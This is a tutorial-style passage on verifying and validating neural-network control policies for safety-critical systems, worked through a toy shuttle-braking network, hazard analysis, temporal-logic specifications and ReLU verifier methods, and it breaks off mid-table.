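# Verification and Validation of Learned Control Policies in Safety-Critical Systems

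## Learned controllers and the two questions to ask after training

A learned control policy is a program that controls a physical system using rules acquired through training rather than written by a programmer. Most are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. During training, a computer adjusts the constants in these chains, called weights, until the program scores well at its task. Engineers train such policies to steer aircraft and cars and to run machinery such as rolling mills. Where a wrong action can injure people, someone has to judge the trained policy before it runs, using both verification and validation. Verification checks the policy against a precise written requirement. Validation checks that the policy does what people need in the conditions where it will run. A policy can pass either check and fail the other, and good training results do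 not show that it will pass either.

### Policy, plant and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as a car or an aeroplane, the *plant*. The *policy* is the function that maps sensor measurements to the next action. Each action changes the plant, the sensors measure the result, and the policy uses that measurement to choose another action. This cycle is called the *closed loop*.

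An invented shuttle has all three parts and will serve as the running example from here to the end. It is a small driverless vehicle travelling at v metres per second when a stop signal arrives. From that moment the policy receives the current speed and returns a braking rate in metres per second squared:

f(v) = max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1)

This is a complete but tiny neural network. Each max(0, …) is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common kind of unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The network subtracts one unit's output from the other's. At 0.5 metres per second the units give 0.5 and 0, so the shuttle brakes at 0.5. At 2 metres per second they give 2 and 1, so it brakes at 1. Above 1 metre per second the braking rate is always 1, and below that it equals the speed, so the shuttle stops gently.

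The plant is the shuttle's motion. In the simplest model, the brakes deliver exactly what the policy commands and nothing else slows the vehicle, so the speed changes at the rate dv/dt = −u, where u is the braking rate. Substituting f(v) for u gives the equation for the closed loop, dv/dt = −f(v). *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) likewise composes the plant with a neural controller, then reasons about the combination. It concentrates on controllers that have no memory, like the shuttle's, which always commands the same braking at a given speed.

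A control policy's outputs affect its later inputs. If a policy receives a speed of 2 m/s and commands a deceleration of 1 m/s², its input a tenth of a second later is 1.9 m/s. If it had commanded 0.5 m/s² instead, that input would be 1.95 m/s, and every later input would differ too. By contrast, when an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the next photograph is unaffected.

After the signal, the shuttle must never travel more than 3 metres, and it must never brake harder than 1.5 metres per second squared. The braking limit applies to each decision, while the distance limit applies to everything that happens until the shuttle stops. Training covered only speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second, but the formula will also return an answer for 5 metres per second.

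### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get the weights of such a policy. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, model the problem as a Markov decision process, with a set of states (for the shuttle, speeds) and a set of actions (braking rates). For each pair of state and action, a reward function gives a number and a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state. A policy is any function from states to actions, and learning is a search for one that collects a lot of reward.

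Training starts from arbitrary weights, and nobody ever tells the network the right braking rate for a given speed. The computer draws a starting speed between 0 and 2 metres per second, lets the policy brake a simulated shuttle until the run ends, and adds up the reward. It repeats this many times, with some randomness in the actions so that it tries different braking rates. Then it adjusts the weights slightly to make actions that led to more reward than usual more likely and the others less likely. After thousands or millions of rounds, the adjustments stop increasing the reward, and the engineers freeze the weights.

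The quantity that this procedure pushes up is

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. E is the expected value, or the average over runs.

### Why a high average reward settles neither question

The formula scores a policy by its average over many runs, but the shuttle must never exceed its limits. In a made-up example, a good run earns 10 points and a run that overshoots the 3-metre limit earns 0. Policy A overshoots in 10 runs out of 1,000, so its average is (990 × 10 + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = 9.9. Policy B never overshoots, but it brakes harder than it needs to and loses half a point for discomfort in every run, so its average is 9.5. Training that maximises the average will produce A, even though only B stays within the limit.

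The engineers can penalize overshoots, but B outscores A only if an overshoot scores below −40. If A overshot once in 1,000 runs instead of ten times, the threshold would be −490. Since nobody knows the failure rate before training, the engineers have to guess the penalty, and a high score afterwards is no evidence that they guessed well. Many tasks have no penalty at all. Mazouni and colleagues note that the reward in goal-directed problems is often sparse, positive at the goal and zero everywhere else, so a run that ends in a crash can earn the same reward as one that harmlessly fails to arrive.

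*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a network trained to control an inverted pendulum, a standard exercise in which the controller has to keep a pole upright. The trained network was unsafe in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs. An engineer who watched ten runs of a policy like that would see no failure more than half the time (0.94 to the tenth power is about 0.54). *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a non-negligible number of safety violations on every benchmark task during training with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm. That is weaker evidence, because a policy in training tries actions partly at random and some will be bad. Both papers are several years old and their tasks are small, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of a controller trained today. Better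 training makes failures rarer, but an engineer still cannot tell from the average whether any remain.

These problems with reward affect verification. Reward poses a different problem for validation, because someone chose what to include in it. If the shuttle's reward leaves out something that passengers care about, a policy can score very well and still give them a bad ride. The average reward also covers only the conditions that occurred in training, so it does not show how the policy performs when the shuttle enters the stop at 4 metres per second, or in any other *exploration gap*, meaning a part of the state space that training rarely or never reached.

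### Building the product right, building the right product

Most textbooks explain verification and validation with a contrast that the software engineer Barry Boehm drew in 1984. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the verification question as "am I building the product right?" and the validation question as "am I building the right product?"

Engineering standards define verification more exactly. The *verification* entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology, reads "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The entry's notes allow inspection, alternative calculations and document reviews as evidence, so a mathematical proof is only one way to verify something. *Verification (glossary)*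 in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, gives the same definition alongside one from a 2015 standard that summarizes verification as "The system was built right."

In July 2025, ISO and IEC put to a vote the final draft of a technical specification on the verification and validation of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft associates verification with system and requirements specifications, and validation with the "implied and explicit needs" of end-users and organisations. It claims only that *some* AI systems can be verified or validated in these senses.

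The word "implied" matters because people can leave out requirements that everybody takes for granted. Neither of the shuttle's two written limits requires it to come to rest, for example. Below 1 metre per second the braking rate numerically equals the speed, so in the simple model the speed drops by about 63 per cent each second and never quite reaches zero. Friction would probably stop a real shuttle, but proving the two written limits would not reveal the problem.

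In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of their software testing textbook, Pezzè and Young (2008) explain why verification and validation feel so different in practice. A specification should be precise enough that people cannot disagree about whether a given behaviour is acceptable. Actual needs are never that precise, so validation always involves human judgement, and with it ambiguity and dispute. Pezzè and Young call a system *useful* if it meets its actual goals and *dependable* if it is consistent with its specification.

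### The chain from need to plant

Between what people want and a vehicle that moves there are several artefacts, and each can fail to match the one before it:

need → written requirement → specification → trained policy → real plant

For the shuttle, the need is that nobody on the crossing ahead gets hit and no passenger falls over. The written requirement might be "after a stop signal the shuttle stops within 3 metres and does not jolt anyone". The specification replaces this with inequalities about distance and braking rate that a computer can check. The policy is f, and the plant is a real shuttle with worn brakes and people in it.

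Deciding whether 3 metres is the right distance is part of validation, and requires asking people who know the crossing. Deciding whether 1.5 is the right limit for "does not jolt anyone" is also validation, though the classification is less clear. Pezzè and Young define verification as a check of consistency between two descriptions, and a requirement and a specification are both descriptions, so this check could count as verification. But "does not jolt anyone" is open to interpretation, and only someone thinking about standing passengers can tell whether 1.5 captures it.

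Checking the policy against the specification is verification. The policy is a function f and the specification is a set of inequalities, so whether f satisfies them is not a matter of opinion. Checking the distance limit also requires a model of how the shuttle moves, because f alone does not determine a distance. Whether that model is accurate enough, including its assumptions about the speed sensor and the brakes, is again a question of validation, at the link from policy to plant. Finally, someone has to compare the running shuttle directly with the original need. Pezzè and Young also classify this check on the final product as validation, since it can reveal failures of the whole development process.

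So verification covers one of the four links, and that link is longer than it is for ordinary software. In the development process Pezzè and Young describe, a system specification is developed into subsystem designs, then specifications of small units, then code, with a verification check between each pair of neighbouring stages. A trained network has none of these intermediate descriptions because, as Mazouni and colleagues put it, the logic of the program has been learned and not coded. The pendulum network has hidden layers of 240 and 200 units, so there are 48,000 weights between those two layers alone, with no documentation of what any of them is for. The verifier therefore has to check the raw weights directly against the specification.

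A trained network can also serve as a specification. If the engineers compress the shuttle's network to fit a cheap onboard computer, they can verify the compressed copy against the original.

### People use the words differently

Other sources use "verification" and "validation" in different senses. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses "validation" for both activities. It covers searching for failures by sampling, estimating the probability of failure, and formal methods for reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can reach. Stanford's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* likewise includes model checking, a classic formal verification technique. The earlier *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the textbook,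 uses "safety validation" more narrowly, for testing in simulation as opposed to formal verification. *Testing and Debugging*, from the CS3110 programming textbook, uses "validation" most broadly, for anything that builds confidence in correct behaviour, including having colleagues read the code.

An older IEEE glossary of software terms nearly reverses the modern usage. It defines validation as evaluating software to determine whether it satisfies specified requirements, which Electropedia calls verification.

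Testing causes the most confusion. Pezzè and Young call it a verification technique because running a program on every possible input would amount to a proof by cases. This is rarely possible. A one-line program that adds two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and they estimate that testing them all at one per nanosecond would take 30,000 years. (This looks like an error, since 2⁶⁴ nanoseconds is roughly 585 years, but exhaustive testing would still be impractical.) Testing that stops earlier may accept a faulty program, and Pezzè and Young call such a technique *optimistic*. The ISO/IEC draft instead groups formal methods, simulation and evaluation as "V&V analysis" and treats testing as a separate activity that the analysis complements.

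From here on, verification means checking the policy against its specification, by proof or exhaustive search where possible. Validation means checking that the policy, the specification and the models serve the real purpose in the real conditions of use. Simulation could count as either. A simulated run that breaks the 3-metre limit violates a written specification, so Pezzè and Young would call the search for such runs verification. Here, as in Corso and colleagues, it counts as validation, because a search that finds no violations doesn't prove there are none, and a surprising run often exposes a bad model or a badly chosen limit rather than a fault in the policy. When reading someone else's safety report, it is best to ignore the label and find out whether the engineers compared the system with a written specification or with what people need.

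### The four cases

With the words fixed, a policy can be in any of four positions. The examples are all versions of the shuttle.

| Verified? | Validated? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A proof covers both limits for speeds from 0 to 2, and trials on the real route confirm that the shuttle stops where and how people need it to. |
| Yes | No | The proof is correct, but the track is wet, the brakes deliver half of what the policy commands, and the shuttle runs into the crossing. |
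| No | Yes | Months of trials on the real route satisfy everyone, but nobody has managed to prove the 3-metre limit. |
| No | No | The shuttle overshoots 3 metres in a test, and it turns out that the crossing is only 2 metres away. |

A controller can be verified but not validated even on a dry track. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* starts from linear controllers, simple formulas that multiply each measurement by a constant, and verifies that they are safe. Such a controller can still do its job poorly. In the extreme case, a shuttle could satisfy both limits by never leaving the depot.

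A "no" under "Verified?" can mean either that the check found a counterexample or that it ended without an answer. A counterexample is a specific speed or run that breaks a limit, and it shows that the policy, or possibly the limit, is wrong. A check can end without an answer even when the policy is safe, because many automated analyses are what Pezzè and Young call *pessimistic*, meaning they can fail to accept a program that has the required property. The shuttle with months of good trials and no proof may be safe, or it may fail at some speed the trials missed, and the trials alone cannot distinguish the two.

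## Writing a specification that can be checked

A proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. The shuttle example used two limits, 3 metres of travel and 1.5 metres per second squared of braking, without explaining where an engineer would get them or whether two are enough. Engineers usually list the ways the system can cause harm, turn each into a requirement, write the requirement as a formula that a computer can evaluate, and state the conditions in which it should hold. They make mistakes at every step, and omissions are the hardest to notice because a missing requirement cannot fail a check.

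### From hazards to requirements

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for deriving written requirements from possible harms. The *STPA Handbook*, by the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, starts with losses, meaning anything unacceptable to the system's stakeholders, such as injury, loss of mission or loss of customer satisfaction. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. "The shuttle is on the crossing after a stop signal" is a hazard, while "brake failure" is only one possible cause of it. Negating the hazard gives the requirement that the shuttle must not be on the crossing after a stop signal.

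| Hazard | Loss | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle reaches the crossing after a stop signal | Injury | Travel at most 3 metres after the signal |
| The shuttle slows so sharply that standing passengers fall | Injury | Never brake harder than 1.5 metres per second squared |
| The shuttle keeps creeping and cannot open its doors | Loss of service | Get below 0.05 metres per second within 5 seconds |

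The last row, which is new, sets a speed threshold low enough for the doors to open, because the speed in the simple model never quite reaches zero.

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and go through each control action. An action can be unsafe if it is never given, is given when it causes harm, is given at the wrong time, or stops too soon or lasts too long. The handbook's example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which might fail to act after landing, act during take-off, act too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. For the shuttle, the obvious worry is a late stop. If the stop signal takes half a second to reach the policy, the shuttle rolls 1 metre at full speed before it starts to brake. Its 2.5-metre stop becomes 3.5 metres, which breaks the limit even though nothing in f is wrong.

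Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the aircraft's wheel speeds briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is operating, and the brake controller wrongly treats the aircraft as stopped. Similarly, if the shuttle's wheels lock on ice, its sensor reads zero, and because f(0) = 0, the policy releases the brakes while the shuttle is still sliding.

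A trained policy makes this analysis harder, because a single network has no separate modules to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into phases, test the policy in each one, and add disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays to see which unsafe actions it takes. Their example is a simulated delivery drone that must stay 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of its target. It got past a single tree in every run in winds up to 2.25 metres per second, in 95 per cent of runs at 4.5, in 55 per cent at 9 and in 40 per cent at 18. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. The evidence for that limit is thin. The plotted trajectories come in sets of 20 runs, so 95 per cent probably means one failure, and a drone with a 10 per cent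 failure rate would do at least that well about 39 per cent of the time.

Requirements can also get lost between the steps. Senczyszyn and colleagues list failing to reach the target as a hazard, but both of their system-level constraints concern distance from obstacles. The drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to obstacles in calm air, in runs they counted as successes. Yet their earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), describe the calm-air baseline as keeping the minimum separation. Using a computer to evaluate one formula on every recorded run would have prevented these conflicting accounts.

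### Single decisions and whole trajectories

A property of single decisions consists of a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The braking limit, for example, requires that f never return more than 1.5 for any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second. Checking such a property doesn't require a model of the shuttle, because the property refers only to f, but it does require special proof methods if the network is large. A related kind of property compares two decisions, for example by requiring that the shuttle never brake less at a higher speed.

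The distance limit is a *safety* property of the whole trajectory from the signal onwards. It forbids a set of states, here every state in which the shuttle has travelled more than 3 metres, and being in that set for even a moment violates the limit. The 5-second requirement is a *progress* property (many authors say *liveness*). It requires the shuttle to reach some set of states, here within a fixed time.

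A policy can satisfy the safety properties but fail the progress property. Suppose training had produced g(v) = 0.7v instead of f. Starting from 2 metres per second, g brakes at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared and travels 2/0.7 ≈ 2.86 metres, so it respects both limits. But it takes ln(40)/0.7 ≈ 5.3 seconds to get below 0.05 metres per second. f takes about 4.0 seconds, 1 second to slow from 2 to 1 metres per second and ln(20) ≈ 3.0 seconds to slow from 1 to 0.05.

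### Temporal logic and the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines ordinary comparisons with three operators. G means "always", F means "eventually", and U means "until", and each takes a time window. With u for the braking rate, d for the distance since the signal and v for the speed, the shuttle's properties are:

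- G[0,∞) (u ≤ 1.5)
- G[0,∞) (d ≤ 3)
- F[0,5] (v < 0.05)

The time windows matter as much as the limits. If someone shortens the distance window to 5 seconds and the policy stops braking once the speed falls to 0.04 metres per second, the shuttle satisfies all three formulas but then rolls past the 3-metre mark after about 18 seconds.

Each formula is either true or false of a given run, but a computer can also work out a margin (the literature calls it *robustness*), which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) lists the rules. For an upper limit, the margin at each moment is the limit minus the value. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger,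 and "not" changes the sign. Here is the shuttle stopping from 2 metres per second under f:

| Time (s) | v | d | 1.5 − u | 3 − d | 0.05 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 3.000 | −1.950 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 | −0.950 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 2.132 | 1.132 | 0.868 | −0.318 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 2.365 | 1.365 | 0.635 | −0.085 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 2.450 | 1.450 | 0.550 | 0.0002 |
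| 5 | 0.018 | 2.482 | 1.482 | 0.518 | 0.032 |

The braking margin is the smallest number in its column, 0.5. The distance margin is 0.518 over these 5 seconds and shrinks towards 0.5 as the shuttle creeps forward. The progress margin is the *largest* number in the last column, 0.032. The margin for all three properties together is the smallest of the three, 0.032. For g, the speed after 5 seconds is still 0.060, so the progress margin is −0.010.

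The margin is conservative. As *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) explains, it never exceeds the size of the change to the signal that would flip the verdict, so this run would still pass if every value were off by less than 0.032. The combined margin can mislead, though, because it compares metres with metres per second. The progress property seems the closest to failing only because its limit, 0.05, is a small number. As a share of each property's limit, the margin is 33 per cent for braking, 17 per cent for distance and 63 per cent for progress, so distance is the closest to failing relative to its limit.

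### The operating domain and the assumptions

The specification has to state the conditions that all of these numbers depend on. The full specification is that if the shuttle starts between 0 and 2 metres per second, and the assumptions about the sensor, the brakes and other people hold, then the three formulas hold. It does not cover behaviour outside those conditions. For the shuttle, it is easy to calculate how far off each assumption can be before the shuttle breaks a limit.

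| Assumption | What the shuttle tolerates |
|---|---|
| It starts at 2 metres per second or less | Up to 2.23 metres per second |
| It starts braking as soon as the signal arrives | A delay of up to 0.25 seconds |
| The brakes deliver what the policy commands | Down to about 84 per cent |
| The speed sensor is accurate | No constant under-reading: a sensor that reads 0.1 too low leaves the shuttle rolling at 0.1 metres per second, and it passes 3 metres after about 7 seconds |

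The first three tolerances share the same spare half metre, so they can't all be used in full at once. With a delay of only 0.1 seconds, the brakes already have to deliver about 90 per cent.

In some domains, no policy can satisfy the specification. Braking from 3 metres per second at the full 1.5 metres per second squared takes exactly 3 metres, so above that speed no policy can satisfy both safety limits. Such conflicts are harder to spot in a long specification, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents an automatic way to check whether any signal could satisfy a set of formulas.

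Assumptions about other people need the same treatment. According to slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a car, because another driver can always force a collision. A useful requirement has the form "never crash *unless*", and the engineers have to work out the exceptions. From 2 metres per second, a shuttle that obeys the braking limit needs at least 1.33 metres to stop, so no permitted policy can stop in time for someone who steps out 1 metre ahead. The specification should therefore include an assumption about how close to the shuttle people may step out.

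### Translation errors

Most requirements start as ordinary sentences, and the person who translates them can easily pick the wrong operator. If an engineer writes F instead of G in the distance property, the margin becomes the largest value of 3 − d, which is 3 at the moment of the signal, before the shuttle has moved. Every run then passes, including one that goes through the crossing.

Language models make the same kind of mistake. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested seven models on 500 requirements written by experts. One small model translated a requirement that a window blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes" into a formula that only required the blind to be closed at some moment during that time. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o treated an "unless" as a simple negation when the word meant "until a condition occurs".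 The strong models in Ye and Yin's test got about 89 per cent right in one attempt. When the system restated each formula in plain language and a user could correct it, accuracy rose to between 98.0 and 99.2 per cent.

In an experiment reported in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 participants read formulas that constrained a team in a simple game of capture the flag, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the formulas would win. They chose from three possible answers and were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve specifications, including bad ones. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Plain English versions of the formulas made no significant difference.

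The two studies set different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Ye and Yin's users compared a sentence with something they already had in mind. Siu and colleagues asked people to work out everything that a set of formulas still *allows*, including behaviour nobody had described to them. They suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking. Noticing a missing requirement also means working out what the formulas allow, so a reviewer who confirms that every formula means what its author intended may still overlook the omission.

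### Proofs for 174 controllers, and a stall

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) encountered such a gap in a simulated steel mill. Hot rolling thins a heated slab in a series of passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the slab's height, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write controllers as short Python programs and improve them based on their scores in the simulator. The best averaged 55.5 points on the eight jobs used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller.

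They then checked 174 of the programs against 11 specifications. Three were safety rules that a program must never thin the slab below its target, exceed the mill's reduction limit for one pass, or output a negative reduction. Three said that outputs must change in a sensible direction, such as a larger reduction for a thicker slab. Three required each output to respond to the relevant inputs, and two required consistency, such as the same output for the same input.

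The automatic solver Z3 proved the three safety properties for all 174 programs and every input in the stated ranges. At each step the simulator gives the program a list of allowed actions, called a mask, and the proof shows that any action on that list satisfies the three properties. The proof is therefore strong evidence that the mask is right but weaker evidence about the programs. The properties did not cover forces on the machinery, and on 81 test jobs the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for the hand-written controller.

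The researchers next tried 42 unfamiliar jobs, with thicker slabs, thinner targets and other changes. The best program failed to finish 5 of them, and the hand-written controller failed to finish 2. In one job, the program had to roll a 100-millimetre slab down to 2 millimetres. It got to 5.400015 millimetres, which left 3.400015 to remove. The program has a finishing rule that removes everything left if the mask allows a reduction that large. The mask works in steps of 0.1 and allowed up to 3.4, so the amount left was over the limit by fifteen millionths of a millimetre. The program fell back on its ordinary rule and chose a reduction of 0.5 millimetres. The simulator ignores any reduction below 1 millimetre, so the slab stayed as it was, and the program repeated this choice until the job ran out of passes.

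The audit had reported no errors in this program because the program never thins a slab too far and none of the 11 specifications required progress. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line property that would have caught the stall: if at least 1 millimetre remains and the mask allows a 1-millimetre pass, the program must take off at least 1 millimetre. This property concerns a single decision, so a solver can check it without simulating the mill. It would not guarantee that every job finishes, since a job allows only 25 passes, and 25 passes of 1 millimetre would remove only 25 millimetres from a 100-millimetre slab.

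The operating domain is only part of the explanation. The proofs covered targets from 5 to 15 millimetres, so they did not apply to a 2-millimetre job. But the fault also occurs inside those ranges. With a target of 5 millimetres, the program requests a 2.0-millimetre reduction when the slab is 7.00 millimetres thick, but only 0.7 millimetres when it is 7.05. The simulator would ignore the 0.7-millimetre request too.

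Checking so many programs also exposed faults in the audit tool. Four of them caused false alarms or crashes. In two of these, the tool's test masks differed from the simulator's, and it wrongly flagged 22 programs. The fifth fault produced false proofs. When the tool met Python code that it could not translate into logic, it kept the variable's old value. For the best program, it therefore analysed a height reduction that was always zero and "proved" that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The jump from 2.0 to 0.7 violates that property. The tool produced the same false proof for 62 other programs, and 207 test inputs also missed the violation in the best one. The formula for a different property compared a fixed expression with itself, so the solver proved it for all 174 programs. After the researchers corrected the formula, the solver proved it for 98. False proofs are easier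 to overlook than false alarms, which somebody has to deal with, and the team found these only because they audited the whole population of programs.

### Looking for the properties nobody wrote

Analysts can find a missing progress property by inventing a useless policy and checking whether the specification rejects it. A rolling program that always requests a reduction of zero satisfies all three safety properties that Z3 proved. The hazard list can also help if analysts count failing to do the job as a loss. The STPA handbook's example hazards include a satellite that cannot collect its data and a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission.

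Responsiveness checks show which inputs a policy ignores. In the steel study, 53 per cent of the programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. That may be harmless, but an engineer should know about it. For the shuttle, a policy that brakes at 1 whatever the speed stops from 2 metres per second in 2 metres and 2 seconds, so it satisfies all three properties without using its sensor. It also gives a worse ride than f, because the braking drops from 1 to 0 when the shuttle stops and standing passengers lurch. The specification allowed this because it did not limit sudden changes in braking.

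People who share control with the policy are another source of missing requirements. STPA treats them as controllers, with their own actions and possibly mistaken beliefs. Suppose an attendant on the shuttle can open the doors. At 0.3 metres per second, an attendant looking at a phone might believe the shuttle has stopped. Opening the doors then is an unsafe action, but it fits none of the three hazards in the shuttle's table. The handbook's advice in this situation is to suspect a missing hazard, which here is that the doors are open while the shuttle is moving. The matching formula is (doors closed) U[0,5] (v < 0.05). The "until" operator also requires the second condition to become true within the window, so this formula includes the progress property.

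Operators should review the list, since they know what goes wrong on an ordinary day. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an STPA of a reinforcement-learning insulin controller by three analysts, one of whom had worked extensively with physicians. Asking operators to approve a page of formulas is a poor form of review, given how badly Siu and colleagues' participants did. The researchers suggest showing example runs alongside the formulas, or asking people to choose the valid specification from several. For the shuttle, an engineer could animate runs that satisfy every formula, including the constant-braking one, and ask a driver which she would refuse to ride in.

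## Verifying the network by itself

Network-level verification means proving a property of single decisions, such as the shuttle's braking limit. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes it as the most mature way to verify learned policies. The survey defines the problem by a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. A program called a verifier must decide whether any input in X produces an output in Y. If none does, the property holds for every input in X, including those that testing would miss.

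For the shuttle, X is every speed from 0 to 2 metres per second and Y is every braking rate above 1.5. Policies that choose from a list of actions fit the same form. In the survey's example, a robot scores three actions (forward, left and right) and takes the highest-scoring one. When an obstacle is straight ahead, X is a small box around the sensor readings, wide enough to cover the sensor noise, and Y is every output in which "forward" has the highest score.

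### Searching for a counterexample

A ReLU unit is *active* when it passes its input on and *inactive* when it returns zero. Once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and linear formulas are easy to check. Call the shuttle's two units a = max(0, v) and b = max(0, v − 1), so that the braking rate is a − b. Between 0 and 2 metres per second, a simply equals v. That leaves two cases:

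- If b is inactive, the speed is at most 1. The braking rate equals the speed, so it is at most 1 too.
- If b is active, the speed is at least 1. The braking rate is v − (v − 1), which is always 1.

Neither case contains a braking rate above 1.5, so the limit holds.

The number of cases to check doubles with every unit, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) skips most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints, by treating the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU relation.

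A question with the answer "yes" shows how it works. Does the shuttle ever brake at 0.5 or harder?

1. Start with a speed of 0, which gives a braking rate of 0. That is too low.
2. Raise the output of a to 0.5, so that the braking rate is 0.5. The input of a is still 0, so its input and output now disagree.
3. Repair this by raising the input of a to 0.5. That input is the speed, so the speed becomes 0.5 as well.
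4. The input of b is now −0.5 and its output is 0, which agree. Every constraint holds, and the answer is "yes, at 0.5 metres per second".

The search never had to consider whether a unit was active. Reluplex does this only after it has repaired the same unit five times without success. It then splits the search into two branches, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable as it searches. If the range shows that a unit's input can't be negative, the unit must be active and doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample.

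### Why some networks defeat every method

In the worst case the search still takes exponential time, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems built this way. Each starts from a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the puzzle is to set the variables to true or false so that every clause holds.

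To turn the puzzle into a network, give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause above becomes one ReLU unit:

max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r)

This equals 1 if p and r are false and q is true, the only setting that makes the clause false, and 0 for every other true-or-false setting. Inputs of 0.5 could make the clause units 0 without solving the puzzle, so the network also includes a penalty p − max(0, 2p − 1) for each variable, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network adds up all the clause units and penalties. The sum can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution.

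A verifier that could quickly decide whether any given ReLU network can output zero would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this, and computer scientists call problems at least this hard *NP-hard*. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and trained networks are usually much easier to verify than such puzzles are to solve, but an engineer can't tell in advance how long a particular proof will take.

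### Bounding the output

Verifiers can also work forwards, from the range of the inputs to a range that must contain every output. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, handles each operation separately. For speeds from 0 to 2, a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. These ranges allow a − b to be as low as 0 − 1 = −1 and as high as 2 − 0 = 2, so the braking rate lies between −1 and 2.

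If the computed range had not overlapped Y, it would have proved that the network obeys the limit. Here it contains rates between 1.5 and 2, which are in Y, so the result is inconclusive, even though the true braking rate never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't track that both units receive the same speed. It combines a = 2, which requires a speed of 2, with b = 0, which requires a speed of 1 or less. Under Marzari and colleagues' formal definition, this approach reports a violation only if the whole computed range lies inside Y. That would prove that *every* input in X is unsafe, so the test misses a policy that fails at only a few inputs.

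Linear bound propagation keeps formulas in v instead of plain numbers. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line α(v − 1) never rises above max(0, v − 1), so the braking rate is at most v − α(v − 1). The largest value of this expression over speeds from 0 to 2 is 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives the old bound of 2, but a slope of 1 gives 1, which is the exact maximum and proves the limit in a single step. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes. In deeper networks, even the best slopes usually give somewhat loose bounds.

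### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can cut the problem into pieces and bound each piece separately. This is called *branch and bound*. Here it is for the shuttle with interval bounds:

| Speeds | a | b | Braking rate a − b | Proved at most 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | No, so split |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | No, so split |
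| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
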